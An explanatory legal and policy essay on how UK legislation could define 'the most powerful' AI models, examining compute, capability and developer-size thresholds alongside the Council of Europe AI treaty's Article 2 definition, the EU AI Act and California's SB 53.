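# Defining "the most powerful" AI models in law, and what the Council of Europe treaty definition can contribute

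## Why "the most powerful AI models" needs a legal definition

Some governments want to impose legal duties on the developers of a few leading artificial intelligence (AI) models and leave most other AI under ordinary law. To do this, legislators have to specify which models they mean in words that developers can apply to their own work and courts can interpret. The phrase "the most powerful" has no settled meaning in law or computer science. A statute that used it without defining it would leave companies to guess whether they had any duties, and regulators to work out the scope of the law one dispute at a time.

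The United Kingdom is a useful case because its government promised such a law in 2024 and has not yet published a draft.

### The British promise

Labour's 2024 election manifesto, in its chapter *Kickstart economic growth*, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, *The King's Speech 2024*, which set out the UK government's legislative programme on 17 July, promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Most of the promises around that sentence are followed by the title of a bill in brackets, but the AI promise is not. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, found nothing in the background briefing notes about what the legislation would contain.

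Lord Vallance, the science minister, gave the fullest account of the promised AI Bill's intended scope on 15 October 2024, during House of Lords questions about the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which the UK had signed the month before. According to Hansard (2024), Parliament's official record, Earl Russell asked whether the government would implement the treaty through the bill. Vallance answered that the treaty would come before Parliament in the usual way and that the bill was "a different proposition". He said a few minutes later that an AI Act would apply "only to the limited number of companies at the very forefront of AI" and to "models of tomorrow which carry particular risk".

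The previous, Conservative government made the case for such a narrow law in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in February 2024, before Labour's pledge. Ministers argued that for most AI, regulators should focus on use, because the risk depends on where and how people use the technology. Highly capable general-purpose models were harder to regulate this way. A single flaw in one of them could cause harm across many sectors at once, no existing regulator had a suitable remit, and the businesses that deployed them might be poorly placed to find or fix their faults. A definition can therefore be judged by how well it identifies the models whose risks are not covered by rules on use.

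Ministers knew by then that it would be hard to define which models count as the most powerful. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government which criteria would trigger legislation, and suggested measures of model performance and computing power, Computer Weekly reported in *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

The government did little to act on its "handful of companies" pledge. In a written answer of January 2025, which the UK Parliament published as *Artificial Intelligence*, it repeated the pledge and added that its proposals would make the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, permanent. On 26 January 2026, a peer complained in the Lords that the government had produced neither a consultation nor a draft in 18 months. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, the minister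 replied that existing expert regulators covered most AI systems, and declined to speculate about legislation in future sessions.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

There is still no government bill. The institute, now the AI Security Institute, examines leading models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that binding rules could follow if those agreements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

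Two parliamentary committees have since asked for more than that. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which calls for an AI Bill covering every sector. The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, says the bill should sort AI by level of risk and impose heavier duties on the higher levels. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the committee also recommended that developers of powerful models be required to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute for testing, and that Parliament prohibit the development of "very powerful" systems, such as a superintelligence that might evade human control.

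In mid-November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It lists ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards, and the list as reproduced by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL) begins with missing definitions of unacceptable harms and of risk thresholds. The committee also proposed that ministers answerable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the result.

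These proposed laws differ considerably in scope. The human rights committee wants a general statute in which the most advanced models are one tier among several. Labour promised a law covering only those models. The business committee's proposal is closer to Labour's manifesto, but it refers to "designated high-risk systems", and a system can be high-risk even if it is far from the most powerful.

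The government has taken up neither plan. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November stressed the role of the existing specialist regulators. Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes to secure them as a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, and has set no timetable for a bill. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he sought a single set of principles and standards for "frontier AI" at the United Nations in September. Putting international principles first only postpones the problem of definition, because states that agree to rules for frontier AI will have to agree on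 what it is.

### Four meanings of "most powerful"

The phrase "the most powerful" suggests a ranking. For its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and the definition reappears in the UK government's paper of February 2024. A ranking changes as models improve, so Parliament need not keep revising a number. But a company's duties can change because a rival releases a new model, and an older model can fall outside the law while remaining just as dangerous. The drafter also has to specify what date "today" refers to. If it is the date of the summit, almost any good model now qualifies. If it is the date on which someone applies the test, somebody has to maintain the ranking.

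Power can also mean the ability to do certain things, regardless of what other models can do. In November, Burnham warned about one such ability, that of AI to build itself without human control (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If the law sets a fixed threshold at that ability, more and more models will cross it as the ability spreads, and in time the law may cover far more than a handful of companies.

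A third meaning is the capacity to cause certain harms. It differs from the second because harm depends on facts outside the model: who can obtain it, what safeguards surround it, and how well defended the victims are. A backbench bill in the current session defines superintelligence this way, as AI capable of serious damage to the UK's security, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

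Finally, the phrase can be shorthand for the products of the largest developers. The reference to "the handful of companies" supports this reading. In 2023 those companies were easy to count, since ministers wrote to seven frontier AI companies before the summit asking for their safety policies.

An invented example shows how far apart these meanings are. Suppose that four models are on the market:

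- A large company's flagship is the best general-purpose model in the world. It can break into a corporate network unaided, and it can also help a novice to make a dangerous pathogen.
- The same company offers a small model that only translates text.
- A start-up's general-purpose model is a year behind the flagship. It can break into the network too, but it knows little biology.
- A university laboratory has a specialist model that designs viruses and can do nothing else.

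If a law ranks general-purpose models and covers only the best, it covers only the flagship. Other tests would each add a different model: the start-up's if the test is the ability to break into a network, the university's if it is the capacity to contribute to a deadly epidemic, and the translation model if it is the size of the developer. Everyone agrees about the flagship, which is probably why politicians have so little trouble with the phrase "the most powerful AI models", and the disputes will be about the other three.

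Vallance's description combined several of these meanings. "Limited number of companies" refers to developers, "at the very forefront" to rank, and "particular risk" to harm. "Models of tomorrow" adds a condition about timing, which would exclude every model already on the market when the law took effect. A minister can reasonably combine these conditions, but a drafter has to decide whether a model must meet all of them or only one. A law that required all of them could cover almost nothing, while a law that required only one could cover a great deal.

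### The terms a drafter needs

An AI model is the trained mathematical object, in practice a huge set of numbers called weights, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a working product built around one or more models, with an interface, tools and settings. The February 2024 paper uses a hypothetical case to show why the difference matters. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The tool is the system, and it is built on a model that a developer outside the UK trained on biased data. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate. The law commonly places liability on the last business in the chain, here the accountancy firm, which had the least chance of finding the fault. A duty attached to the model would fall on the developer, which was the manifesto's aim.

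"Model" and "system" are easy to confuse. In the same paper, a box about highly capable general-purpose AI "systems" gives definitions of "models". In a statute, this confusion would matter because tools change what a product can do without changing the model's weights. A model that can only produce text becomes much more capable once someone connects it to a web browser and lets it run programs. If a law refers to what a model can do, its drafter must specify whether evaluators should test the model alone or with such tools attached.

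Training sets a model's weights through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of operations involved, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Thresholds in this field run to figures like 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. Engineers also write "FLOPS", with a capital S, for operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. A training compute threshold applies to the total, so a statute that confused the two would be meaningless.

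A law about the most powerful models needs a base definition, which settles what counts as AI, and a cut-off test, which picks out the most powerful models from everything the base definition covers. Tax law has the same structure: one provision defines income, and another sets the point at which the higher rate begins. Even a careful definition of income doesn't identify the high earners. The cut-off test may be a compute threshold, a capability threshold (a line set by what evaluations show a model can do) or an entity-based test, which is based on the developer's revenue or research spending. A capability threshold puts the second meaning of "powerful" into law, and an entity-based test puts the fourth. A compute threshold matches none of the four, because it uses the amount of computation as a stand-in for ability. The February 2024 paper rightly called compute a "proxy".

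Any cut-off test will cover some models the law was not aimed at (over-inclusion) or miss some that it was (under-inclusion), and a single test can do both. If Parliament in the invented example wanted to prevent epidemics, a test of company size would put duties on the maker of a harmless translator but not on the laboratory with the virus designer.

### Why the duty comes first

The manifesto promised "binding regulation" and the King's Speech promised "requirements", but neither specified what developers would have to do. That gap is at least as serious as the vagueness of "most powerful", because a developer can apply a test only to facts that exist when the duty begins.

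| Duty | What the developer knows when the duty begins | Tests it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator before training | Planned computing budget; its own revenue and spending | Compute threshold; entity-based test |
| Protect the weights during training | Compute used so far; results from unfinished versions | The same, with provisional evidence of capability |
| Test the model before release | The finished model and how it performs | Any of the above, a full capability threshold, or a ranking |
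| Report incidents after release | How people use the model and what has gone wrong | Any of the above, or a test of harm that has occurred |

A capability threshold cannot be the basis for a duty to give notice before training (the first row), however well it expresses Parliament's concern. A company about to start training can work out whether the run will pass 10^26 FLOP, because it knows how many chips it has booked and for how long, but it cannot evaluate a model that does not exist yet. The February 2024 paper conceded that developers do not always know what a model can do before they test it.

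Developers can try to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. The same paper proposed initial thresholds based on "forecasts of capabilities", combining training compute with benchmark tests in areas of particular risk, and judged that the two together predicted ability reasonably well for the time being. But before training, the only benchmark results available come from earlier models, and the developer has to predict how the next one will compare. A law could make the duty depend on that prediction, but it would then have to deal with companies that predict too low, in good faith or otherwise.

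A duty to test before release is easier, since the finished model is there to examine. But it is also circular if it applies only to models above a capability threshold, because a developer must then test its model to find out whether the duty applies. The usual solution is to use compute or company size as a simple first screen to decide which models need a full evaluation. "Release" also needs a careful definition, because a company can use a model in its own research for months without offering it to anyone. The business committee included weak controls on internal deployment among the ten gaps it identified.

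The proposals before Parliament call for different tests. The human rights committee's plan to have developers submit new models to the institute could work with a capability threshold, if a simpler rule determined which models they had to send. The business committee wants safeguards to apply during development and a regulator able to pause high-risk training, so its test must work before and during a training run. The human rights committee's proposed ban on developing very powerful systems is the hardest to write. The concern is that such systems could evade human control, but the ban has to take effect before anyone can observe that ability, so the statute would have to prohibit something measurable that comes earlier, such as a scale of training or a method.

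The definition also needs to be more accurate when the duty it triggers is heavier. If companies only have to send the regulator a short notice, a company included by mistake has some extra paperwork, so Parliament can set the threshold low and miss very little. But an order to halt a training run may idle thousands of chips for weeks, and a company that receives one by mistake has good reason to go to court. A bill with both duties may well need two thresholds.

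## What the Council of Europe treaty defines, and what it covers

A frontier AI law needs a base definition as well as a threshold, and the UK has already signed a treaty that defines an AI system. The Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI at a conference in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the Law Gazette reported. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, including the UK, and is separate from the European Union (EU). The treaty requires governments to ensure that people develop and use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its definition of an AI system is in Article 2, but it does not define an AI model and has no provisions specific to the most powerful ones.

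### The wording of Article 2

Article 2 of the treaty, as opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024), has two sentences. The first sets the conditions a system must meet to count as an AI system, and most of its phrases exclude very little. The Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, part of a handbook on AI and human rights, explains each phrase in turn.

A "machine-based" system is one that runs on hardware and software. That describes every computer program, so the phrase excludes little other than procedures carried out by people.

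The system must also work "for explicit or implicit objectives". An objective is explicit when a developer encodes it, for instance as a quantity for the system to maximise. It is implicit when an observer has to deduce it from the system's behaviour or training data. Either kind is enough, so a company cannot avoid the definition by arguing that nobody gave its system a goal.

The condition that most narrows the definition is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". If an engineer writes an email filter with a single rule, which blocks any message containing the word "lottery", the engineer has decided how the program gets from input to output. A learning program can instead infer this from 100,000 messages that people have already sorted, by working out which combinations of words are typical of spam. According to the Council of Europe's handbook, inference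 includes both this building phase and the later step in which the finished system produces an output from a new input.

The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the words "such as" leave the list open. The outputs must also be ones that "may influence physical or virtual environments". The word "may" means that possible influence is enough, and virtual environments include email folders.

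The table applies these conditions to both filters and to a chatbot built on a frontier model.

| Condition in Article 2 | Filter with one hand-written rule | Trained spam filter | Chatbot built on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objectives | Block certain messages | Separate spam from wanted mail | Respond usefully to users, plus whatever training has instilled |
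| Infers how to generate outputs | No, an engineer wrote the rule | Yes, from sorted messages | Yes, from a vast body of text and other data |
| May influence an environment | Yes, it moves mail | Yes, it moves mail | Yes, it writes text and may run programs |
| AI system? | No | Yes | Yes |

The trained filter and the chatbot both qualify as AI systems under Article 2, which does not distinguish between them. The article contains no quantities and does not compare systems. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights described AI in similarly broad terms, with uses ranging from email spam filters to powerful tools for scientific discovery.

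Under the second sentence of Article 2, AI systems vary in "their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Autonomy here means the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, and adaptiveness means its capacity to change its behaviour through contact with new data. The sentence sets no minimum level of either, so a system with very little of either still qualifies, even though the reference to levels might suggest a scale.

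Autonomy and adaptiveness would also be poor measures of power. The Council of Europe's handbook treats decisions as the most autonomous kind of output, because they act directly on the system's environment. A spam filter may make thousands of decisions a day with nobody watching and adapt each time its user marks a message as junk. A frontier model that gives a person the design for a pathogen has only produced content, and its weights may stay fixed after release.

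The EU's AI Act puts the same two ideas, autonomy and adaptiveness, in the definition itself. In the text that accompanies the Act's *Recital 12*, an AI system is one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A lawyer could argue from this wording that a system with no autonomy falls outside the Act, but the treaty's wording gives that argument much less support.

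### Why the definition is so broad

The Council of Europe (2024) published the treaty with an Explanatory Report that comments on it article by article. Paragraph 23 traces the definition of an AI system in Article 2 to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which revised its own definition on 8 November 2023. The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 already contains the new wording. The negotiators chose it partly for the quality of the OECD's work. They also wanted countries to use the same terms, so that international instruments on AI would fit together in domestic law.

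Paragraph 24 describes the definition as broad. The drafters wanted it to be precise but abstract enough to stay valid as the technology changed. Durability matters because the treaty is hard to amend. Under Article 28, an amendment takes effect only after every Party (a state or organisation bound by the treaty) has accepted it, so one reluctant government could hold up a change indefinitely. A figure such as 10^26 FLOP would have suited the treaty poorly because it could become outdated.

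The same paragraph contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems" that follow rules defined solely by people. This lower boundary is blurred. The Council of Europe's handbook counts rules and code written by people as a form of input, and it lists drawing new conclusions from stored knowledge as something AI systems do. A medical program that combines thousands of hand-written rules to reach a diagnosis might therefore be an AI system, although the filter with one rule is not. Courts may have to settle such cases, but a drafter interested only in frontier models can ignore them, since nobody writes a frontier model's rules by hand.

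According to the drafters, the definition is "not meant to give universal meaning to the relevant term". They wrote it for this treaty, and governments can define AI differently in laws that have another purpose. Under paragraph 24 of the Council of Europe's report, parties can specify the definition further in their own legal systems, for greater certainty and precision, but "without limiting its scope". A British law to carry out the treaty could therefore list techniques that count as inference, but it could not limit the definition of AI to systems built on frontier models, because the UK would still have treaty duties for all the other systems.

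That restriction comes from the Explanatory Report, which is not binding. The report's opening page states that it does not provide an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, though it may help people to understand it. But the treaty itself leads to much the same result. The only reservation (a condition that a state attaches when it joins) that Article 34 permits is for federal states, so the UK could not ratify on the condition that "artificial intelligence system" meant something narrower.

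The restriction applies to laws that implement the treaty. A separate statute on frontier models could use Article 2 as its base definition but apply to very few of the systems Article 2 describes, because the statute would not change the UK's treaty duties regarding the rest.

### Which activities the treaty covers

A system can meet the definition and still fall outside the treaty. Software that selects military targets may well be an AI system under Article 2, but Article 3 excludes national defence altogether. A statute that copied only the definition would not include that exclusion.

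Under Article 3, the Council of Europe treaty covers activities in the lifecycle of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from design to retirement. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report gives examples of lifecycle activities, including building models and fine-tuning existing ones for particular tasks. The treaty therefore covers work on models as a stage in making an AI system, and has no separate rules for models.

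The duties are firmest for the public sector. Each Party must apply the treaty to public authorities at every level, from ministries to town councils, and to private firms acting on their behalf. A company that screens benefit claims under a government contract is covered in the same way as the department that hired it.

Governments have much more choice about how they treat companies acting on their own account, and frontier developers mostly fall into this group. A Party must "address risks and impacts" arising from what these companies do, either by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must announce its choice in a formal declaration. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the second option need not involve new legislation and may include voluntary measures. The AI Security Institute's voluntary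 testing agreements with developers might therefore count towards British compliance.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The entry lists no declaration from the UK, which must make one when it ratifies.

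The exclusion for national security is less strict than the one for defence. A Party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to, and those activities must still comply with international law. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the exclusion depends on the activity, not on who carries it out. If an intelligence agency and a bank use the same model, the agency's use may be exempt while the bank's is not. The treaty still covers ordinary policing as long as national security is not at stake.

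On an ordinary reading, the treaty's national security exclusion does not apply to frontier models merely because many of the fears about them concern national security. The exclusion is for work that protects the state, and a company that trains a commercial model that could help hackers is not doing such work.

The exclusion for research matters more to a frontier AI law. Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe treaty excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trains a model on its own computers would normally be outside the treaty. If the laboratory then tested the model by letting it contact real people without their knowledge, the treaty might apply.

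According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, once a system becomes available, its design and development should in principle comply with the treaty too. This narrows the exclusion and gives developers a reason to take care earlier, but it gives little help to a regulator who wants to be told before a large training run begins or wants the weights guarded during it. The treaty also does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether a company's internal use of a new model ends the exclusion. A frontier AI law with duties during development would need its own provision on scope.

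### How the treaty grades risk

Article 2 of the Council of Europe treaty puts every AI system in one class, but governments do not have to treat them all alike. Paragraph 25 of the Explanatory Report says the definition should be read together with the provisions that adjust measures to risk. The main one is Article 1(2), under which measures must be "graduated and differentiated" as necessary, based on the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

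Article 16 applies the same idea to risk management. Governments must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, taking account of context and intended use as well as severity and probability. These measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life, include monitoring and documentation, and, where appropriate, require testing before first use and after significant modification. Each Party must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. The parliamentary human rights committee's proposed ban on "very powerful" systems would instead prohibit their development.

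A system's place in this grading can have little to do with its power. If a local authority uses a simple trained program to screen 50,000 benefit claims a year, and the program wrongly rejects 2% of them, a thousand people lose money they are entitled to. A government following Article 16 should be stricter about that program than about the best model in the world when a publisher uses it to correct punctuation.

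Suppose the publisher's model is also available to people who want to do harm. Experts put the chance that it will contribute to an epidemic in a given year at one in 10,000, and think such an epidemic would kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but in almost every year the actual toll will be zero. The treaty plainly applies to this kind of harm, since the right to life is a human right. But it contains no formula for combining severity with probability, so a government could reasonably multiply the two or give extreme severity extra weight.

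The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report leaves that judgement to each Party, which is to assess the risks in a given context and balance the competing interests. A government could conclude that frontier models deserve the strictest rules and still act consistently with the treaty, and Article 22 expressly allows Parties to give wider protection than the treaty requires. The government would still have to decide for itself which models count as frontier models.

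### Signed, but not in force

The Council of Europe treaty is not yet in force. Article 30 requires five signatories to ratify it first, including at least three Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May, and its overview of the treaty lists the EU as the only Party.

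The EU counts towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three that must come from member states, because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe. At least four more ratifications are therefore needed, including three from member states. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth ratification. If all four arrived in December 2026, it would come into force on 1 April 2027.

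Some web pages say the treaty is already in force. For example, an update labelled August 2025 in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reports ratifications by the UK, France and Norway and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. The Treaty Database contradicts this. The UK and Norway have signed but not ratified the treaty, and France has not signed it. A drafter who relied on the update would wrongly conclude that the UK was already bound.

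Many governments have signed the treaty, but few have ratified it. In September 2026 the Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported an analysis of this gap by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Governments improve their reputations by signing a binding treaty on AI, while its institutions have yet to start work. Ratification often requires parliamentary votes and domestic legal reviews. It would also create a Conference of the Parties, which could issue recommendations on how to interpret the treaty, and some governments may be wary of losing freedom to set their own policy. The EU had an easier path to ratification because it already had the AI Act.

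Portfolio notes that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. It would be hard to argue that a British statute limited to frontier models did that, since it would add protection without removing any.

British ministers spoke about ratification several times in 2026 without giving a date. On 3 February Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked when the UK would ratify, and Lord Leong replied for the government with a general account of its international work (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave more detail in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the treaty into effect, because it largely applies existing human rights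 law to AI, but said the work required was extensive. He said it was "still an open question" whether the UK would extend the treaty's obligations to all private companies.

Lord Clement-Jones asked again on 23 June. According to the UK Parliament record, Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, again gave no date. She called the treaty flexible and said it creates no new human rights obligations. She noted that states have broad discretion in implementing it, including through sector-by-sector regulation, the approach the UK already takes.

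In a letter to the Prime Minister dated 17 November, campaigners call for an AI Bill that would, among other things, ratify the treaty (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026). The UK can ratify a treaty without a bill. Ministers lay the treaty before Parliament and can ratify it if neither House objects within 21 sitting days. They need legislation only where domestic law has to change, because a treaty does not change it by itself. If ministers decide that existing law is sufficient, the UK could ratify the Framework Convention without putting Article 2, or any other definition of AI, into a statute.

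## Whether a national law can borrow the treaty definition

A law on frontier AI can use Article 2 of the Council of Europe treaty to define AI systems, but it needs a separate test to identify the most powerful models, because the Article 2 definition covers spam filters as well as every frontier model. California already has a statute that combines a similar definition with a compute threshold, so the method works in practice. It is less clear that a British law would gain much from it.

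### Wide enough for a base, too wide for a cut-off

A base definition has to include every model the cut-off test might later need to pick out, including kinds that nobody has built yet. Article 2 does this because it names no technique or type of hardware. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase, "machine-based system", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) apply it to quantum computers and to biological systems that can compute. Under the guidelines, a system can infer either by learning from data or by reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. A model that used something new instead of today's neural networks would probably still count as an AI system.

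The extra breadth does no harm as long as the law imposes no duties on a system merely for meeting the base definition. The AI Act works this way. According to the European Commission, the vast majority of systems that meet the Act's definition are not subject to any regulatory requirements under it.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a backbench peer, took the opposite course in his *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (UK Parliament, November 2023), which has a broad definition of AI and no cut-off. Ministers would have to make regulations requiring any business that "develops, deploys or uses AI" to appoint an AI officer, and any person involved in training AI to give a new authority a record of the third-party data they used. A bakery that uses a trained spam filter would probably need an AI officer, and a student who trained such a filter for coursework would have to report to the authority.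 The bill returned to the Lords on 4 March 2025 (UK Parliament record) with its text unchanged (Whittaker, *AI Regulations for the UK*).

The same breadth makes Article 2 useless as a cut-off. Spam filters and chatbots both count as AI systems under it, and so would products built on any of the four models in the invented market: the flagship, the translator, the start-up's model and the virus designer.

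### The OECD family of definitions

The Council of Europe treaty's definition differs from its OECD source only in saying that outputs "may", rather than "can", influence an environment. Barristers at Doughty Street Chambers describe the treaty's definition as almost identical to the one in the EU's AI Act.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, is more distantly related to the treaty definition. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws.

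British law already has a definition of AI from outside the family. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021) regulations specify which company takeovers buyers must report to the government. They define AI as technology that enables a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret the data in a way "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. Lord Holmes copied this wording into his bill.

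| | Treaty, Article 2 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | California's SB 53 | Lord Holmes's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | AI system | AI system | AI model | AI |
| Autonomy | A remark in a second sentence | Part of the definition | Part of the definition | Not mentioned |
| Adaptiveness | A remark in a second sentence | Optional | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Outputs | Open list, including content | Open list, including content | Any outputs | Closed list, plus a separate line for generative AI |
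| What narrows it | Nothing in the definition | Risk categories, and separate rules for general-purpose models | Generality, training compute and developer revenue | Nothing |

The last two rows matter most to a drafter. The 2021 British wording lists recommendations, predictions and decisions, but not content such as text or images. By 2023, when chatbots were widely used, Lord Holmes had to add a subsection stating that AI includes generative AI. The treaty's list includes "content" and begins with "such as", so a new kind of output would not require an amendment.

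The treaty also handles autonomy better than the two statutes do. The OECD used to describe AI systems as operating with "varying levels" of autonomy, but dropped the phrase because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changed over time. The EU kept the older phrase. California defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which is very close to the reading the OECD wanted to prevent. A developer could argue that a model with a fixed level of autonomy is not an AI model under Californian law. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat the statute, but a developer could not make the argument at all under the treaty's wording.

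Identical words can come to mean different things in different places. The European Commission counts a trained spam filter as an AI system, yet its guidelines exclude systems based on linear or logistic regression, which are long-established statistical methods for fitting a formula to data. The Commission accepts that such systems can infer, but says they do not go beyond "basic data processing". Engineers have built many spam filters with logistic regression, so the same filter could be inside the definition under one paragraph and outside it under another. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission says it will update the guidelines as new cases arise. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

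None of this uncertainty comes anywhere near a frontier model.

### California's layers

SB 53 confirms that a legislature can put OECD-style wording under a cut-off test. The AGORA text defines its terms in four steps:

1. An AI model is a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs, in words close to the OECD's.
2. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.
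3. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
4. A large frontier developer is a developer of frontier models whose revenue, with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The spam filter counts as an AI model at the first step but is excluded at the second. No duty in the act depends on the first step alone. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a basic report when they release a model. Only the large ones must also publish and follow a full plan for managing catastrophic risk.

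The review clause also treats the layers differently. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The clause does not cover the definitions of "artificial intelligence model" and "foundation model". The legislature evidently expected the frontier cut-off to go out of date well before the base definitions.

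The UK has its own precedent for two layers, but a less successful one. The takeover regulations of 2021 define AI, then cover only companies that research or produce it for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. Apparently these purposes did not narrow the definition enough, because in March 2026 the government decided to change the AI schedule, along with several others, so that it would receive fewer reports of low-risk deals. The government said the old rules would stay in force until new secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under a statute) took effect.

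### Three ways to borrow the words

A statute can repeat the words of Article 2. It can also give "AI system" the meaning in Article 2 as it stood on a fixed date, such as 5 September 2024, when the treaty opened for signature. Or it can refer to Article 2 "as amended from time to time", so that the British definition changes whenever Article 2 is amended.

| Method | Who can change the definition | What a court interprets | Main drawback |
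|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the words | Parliament, or ministers if it gives them the power | A British statute | The text may drift away from the OECD's |
| Refer to the treaty on a fixed date | The same | The treaty, as part of a British statute | The treaty's purpose and drafting history come with it |
| Refer to the treaty as amended | The parties to the treaty | The treaty in its latest form | Parliament gives up control |

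Parliament has sometimes accepted the loss of control that comes with the third method. In 2015 it amended the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 so that ministers could write shipping rules that refer to international instruments as modified from time to time. This suits shipping because international bodies often revise its technical standards. The Council of Europe treaty is a poor candidate for this method. Every party must accept an amendment, so the British definition would hardly ever change. A state that has signed but not ratified the treaty is not a party, so other governments could in principle change the definition in a British statute without the UK's consent.

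If the UK ratified the treaty, it could block any amendment, although ministers would decide whether to do so. They would lay the amendment before Parliament under the same 21-day procedure that applies to a new treaty, and neither House would have to vote on it.

The parties could also change how people read Article 2 by issuing a recommendation on its interpretation. This would not amend the treaty, so even a reference to the treaty "as amended" would not make the recommendation British law. A judge interpreting the treaty's words might still give it some weight.

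### How a British court would read the clause

UK courts treat international law and domestic law as separate systems, an approach called dualism. In the International Tin Council case of 1989, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a treaty is not part of English law until legislation makes it so. If a British statute used the Article 2 definition, the definition would therefore have legal force because Parliament enacted it, even if the treaty had not yet come into force or had ended.

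A treaty can still affect how judges read a statute, because they presume that Parliament does not intend to break the UK's international obligations. In *Salomon v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* (1966), the Court of Appeal used a customs treaty to interpret an Act that never mentioned it, because the Act was plainly meant to implement the treaty. The presumption only helps a judge choose between two possible meanings, and in the *Brind* case of 1991 the House of Lords refused to use it to bring into domestic law a treaty that Parliament had not incorporated.

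The presumption that Parliament intends to comply with the UK's treaty obligations is weak for the AI treaty at present, because signing a treaty creates almost no obligations beyond the duty not to defeat its purpose. Judges would have more reason to prefer a reading that fits the treaty if the UK ratified it before legislating. If ratification came after the legislation, its effect would be open to argument.

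Doughty Street Chambers points to a less direct route. The European Court of Human Rights often interprets the European Convention on Human Rights in line with other treaties, and might use this one in the same way. British courts must take that court's judgments into account in human rights cases. The treaty could therefore influence a dispute over a local council's use of AI, but it seems unlikely to decide whether a company has trained a frontier model.

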